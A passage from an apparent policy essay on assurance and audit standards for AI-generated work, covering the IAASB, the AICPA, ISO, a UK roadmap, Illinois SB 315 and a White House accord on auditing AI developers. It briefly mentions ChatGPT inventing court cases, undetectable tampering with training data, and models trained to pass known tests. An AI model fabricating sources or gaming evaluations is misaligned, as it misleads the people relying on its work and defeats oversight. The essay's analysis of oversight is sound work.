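The guides cover AI tools in "audit and other assurance engagements", so they could help a provider that uses AI to check the energy report decide whether its tool is good enough. They don't set criteria for the report or a tolerable error rate.

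The proposed ISA revisions concern audits of company accounts, but they can affect AI-generated work indirectly. For example, if a company uses AI to estimate how many of its customers will fail to pay, the auditor needs evidence for that estimate, just as if a person had produced it. The revised standards wouldn't apply to an AI-generated market report.

The new catalog topic on "potential new or evolving assurance engagements" could eventually lead to a standard for AI-generated work, but it changes nothing yet. The IAASB doesn't mention such work when it introduces the topic, and adding a topic to the catalog is part of the first step of the process.

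The IAASB's plans also suggest how the board might decide. It is gathering information about assurance on other specific subjects, such as the digital tags that let computers read company reports. It wants to know how close these subjects are to "general-purpose external reporting", because that affects whether they fall within its remit. Unlike a company's published annual report, a private report for one pension fund isn't close to that kind of reporting, so it may be a poor candidate for its own IAASB standard.

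The current work plan also ends in 2027. The IAASB and its partner ethics board surveyed stakeholders about the boards' plans for 2028 to 2031, and the survey closed on 15 May 2026, according to ISCA's *International News*. A separate standard for AI-generated work therefore seems unlikely to take effect before 2030. Until then, ISAE 3000 is the IAASB's standard for a signed conclusion on the energy report.

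### Other bodies that write rules

The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, published a practice aid in October 2026. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use* that it focuses on organizations that use AI in their financial reporting or controls and auditors who use AI in their own work. Like the IAASB's guides, the practice aid is guidance and concerns audits of accounts.

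ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission share a committee on AI, which wrote ISO/IEC 42001. National standards bodies send experts to it, comment on drafts and vote. A draft normally passes if at least two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Countries and other industries therefore have more influence here than at the IAASB, but many of the experts work for companies. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

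The UK government has tried to build up the profession that would do the checking. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Firms specializing in third-party assurance made up a relatively small part of that market. The roadmap estimated that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the government removed barriers to AI adoption. Its plans included a code of ethics and a description of the skills assurers need. The roadmap deals with assurance of AI systems, so it wouldn't give the pension fund a standard for checking a single report. The government's website now labels it a paper of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, and a later government may have other priorities.

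Journals and courts have moved faster on AI-generated work itself. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has recommended that authors disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for the result and not list a chatbot as an author. Also in 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented.

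Journals can enforce these rules by rejecting a paper, and judges can do so by punishing a lawyer. The rules also apply to the specific document a reader relies on. But they mainly require people to check their own work, which counts as no assurance on the accountants' scale. A peer reviewer or an opposing lawyer may find an invented source, but neither gives readers a signed conclusion on whether the whole document is accurate.

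### Laws that require audits

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first US state law of this kind. The requirement applies to the developers, so a consultancy that uses one of their models to write market reports wouldn't need an audit.

Under voluntary assurance, a developer with something to hide can decline to hire an auditor. A legal duty to be audited removes that weakness, but standards are still needed because, without a shared definition of a good audit, a developer can look for the most lenient auditor the law allows.

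Congress has also considered federal rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, contains a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. It has no legal force, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety.

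### The White House accord

Trump instead reached a voluntary agreement with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 29 September 2026. Under the agreement, companies should have four layers: controls that monitor their models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

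The accord therefore provides for independent verification of developers' safety controls, but not of the accuracy of reports their models write.

The companies agreed on the first deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and adopt minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They would also aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline before any checking had begun.

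Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord because it doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might give full access to a firm that has no other business with it, while the other might hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to examine only a few of them.

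Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from rules that favoured accredited assessors. The criticism is still persuasive. Accountants have detailed rules on independence because clients and auditors can easily disagree about whether a relationship is acceptable.

The table compares the texts by their force and by what they cover.

| Text | Force | What it covers |
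|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 (Revised) | Standard | Any suitable subject other than past financial information, including an AI-written report |
| Proposed ISA 330, 500 and 520 | Drafts | Evidence in audits of company accounts |
| IAASB guides on AI-enabled tools | Guidance | Firms' own AI tools |
| AICPA practice aid | Guidance | AI in companies' financial reporting, and auditors' own AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | How an organization manages AI |
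| UK roadmap | Policy paper | The market for assurance on AI systems |
| Journal and court rules | Enforced by editors and judges | AI-assisted papers and court filings, without assurance |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Audits of large AI developers |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Six companies' safety controls |

### Principles or fixed thresholds

Anyone writing a standard for AI-generated work would first have to decide whether to include numerical requirements. The IAASB prefers principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptably low level. Principles can still apply when technology changes, and the roundtable participants thought this was true of the quality management standards. But principles also allow the wide variation in practice that the same participants reported.

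A fixed threshold is easier to compare and enforce. A standard might state that no more than 1 per cent of a report's claims may be wrong. But the consultancy could then meet the threshold without correcting any errors. If 30 of 2,000 claims are wrong, the error rate is 1.5 per cent and the report fails. If the consultancy adds 1,000 trivial but correct claims, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the rate falls to 1 per cent and the report passes.

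A single threshold couldn't suit both an energy report and a proof. A better rule would let the parties set the threshold but require the provider to state it in the conclusion, along with the number of claims checked and the confidence that the sample supports. Readers could then compare reports whose providers had accepted different risks.

A standard setter also has to decide how much to publish. The IAASB publishes its drafts, but the White House won't publish its framework for vetting advanced models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. Keeping test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knows them can train a model to pass. Secret criteria are harder to defend, because users can't interpret a pass without knowing what the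 model had to do. A standard setter could publish the criteria and keep only the test questions secret.

### One standard or one for each field

ISAE 3000 covers almost every subject, so it can't go into detail on any of them. Some fields come to need a more specific standard, as sustainability reporting did. Assurance providers in that field used to rely on ISAE 3000 and a separate standard for greenhouse gas statements. ISSA 5000 draws on both and covers limited and reasonable assurance. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), using ISSA 5000 across engagements makes reports comparable between companies and countries.

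AI-generated work may be too varied for a single detailed standard. An energy report, a proof and a valve controller have little in common except the technology that produced them, and knowing the technology is little help in deciding how to check them. A standard that covered all three would probably end up as general as ISAE 3000.

It seems more sensible to keep one general standard for independence, levels of assurance and the wording of conclusions, and let each field write its own criteria. Mathematicians could decide who must read a formal statement, and drug regulators who must approve a specification. The general standard could add a few rules for common faults in AI output, such as a requirement to confirm that cited sources exist. The main risk is that fields write inconsistent rules, so that "limited assurance" on a legal memo involves far more work than on a medical one.

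### The dispute over industry-led standards

The people who know most about AI systems often work for the companies that need checking. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that standards led by industry lack credibility and undermine other efforts. A company that helps write the standards it must meet has a reason to prefer ones it can pass. The paper also warns that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", which makes a company look safer than it is.

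"The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards" proposes a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that could keep revising its standards, because a standard written once would soon be out of date. ChatGPT, for example, changed its underlying model and gained the ability to handle images in less than a year. Developers also once assumed models that only produced text couldn't carry out multi-stage projects, until programs such as AutoGPT used them to do so in early 2023.

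The board would also look beyond the finished model. Manheim and colleagues note that someone can tamper with training data in ways auditors cannot detect in the finished model, so auditors need to examine how the developer built it. They also want audits to consider whether staff take safety seriously, as aviation and nuclear regulators do.

The argument that standards become outdated applies less to criteria for AI-generated work. "Every quotation appears in its source" was a good criterion before ChatGPT and will remain one as models change. The methods of checking will change more quickly, which supports the IAASB's choice to put advice about tools into guidance.

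A separate board doesn't guarantee independence either. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that industries have captured regulators and standard setters in other fields, and that inconsistent national rules for medicines have caused costly duplication. Accountants have faced similar criticism. In 2020, a group of international financial regulators recommended reforms to how the profession's standards are set, and the IAASB now belongs to a foundation separate from the accountants' federation.

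But users of accounts are still poorly represented in its work on AI. Only five of the 243 people at the roundtables were investors or other users of financial statements. Seven of the expert group's 17 members come from large audit firms, and none comes from an investment firm. The audit firms' experience is useful in a guide about their own tools, but the guide's recommendations will also affect them.

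The usual reply is that outsiders lack the access and expertise to do better. Trump told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because of their complexity. The IAASB's catalog supports the point about access, since audit firms struggle to get information even about tools they pay for.

Outsiders' lack of access is a weak reason to let companies write the rules, because a law or contract can grant it. Financial auditors routinely see confidential records without publishing them. Outsiders' lack of expertise is a better reason to involve companies, but companies can advise and comment on drafts without controlling the vote. Desai describes a similar expertise gap among assessors. Technical specialists understand how models behave, and assurance professionals know how to test controls and evidence, but neither background is enough for every part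 of the job.

The objection about expertise mostly does not apply to the energy report. Checking whether a regulator approved a tariff takes knowledge of energy markets but almost no knowledge of how a language model works. The pension fund also knows better than any AI developer which errors would change its decision. A board that wrote standards for AI-generated work would therefore need people who buy and use such work at least as much as people who build the models.
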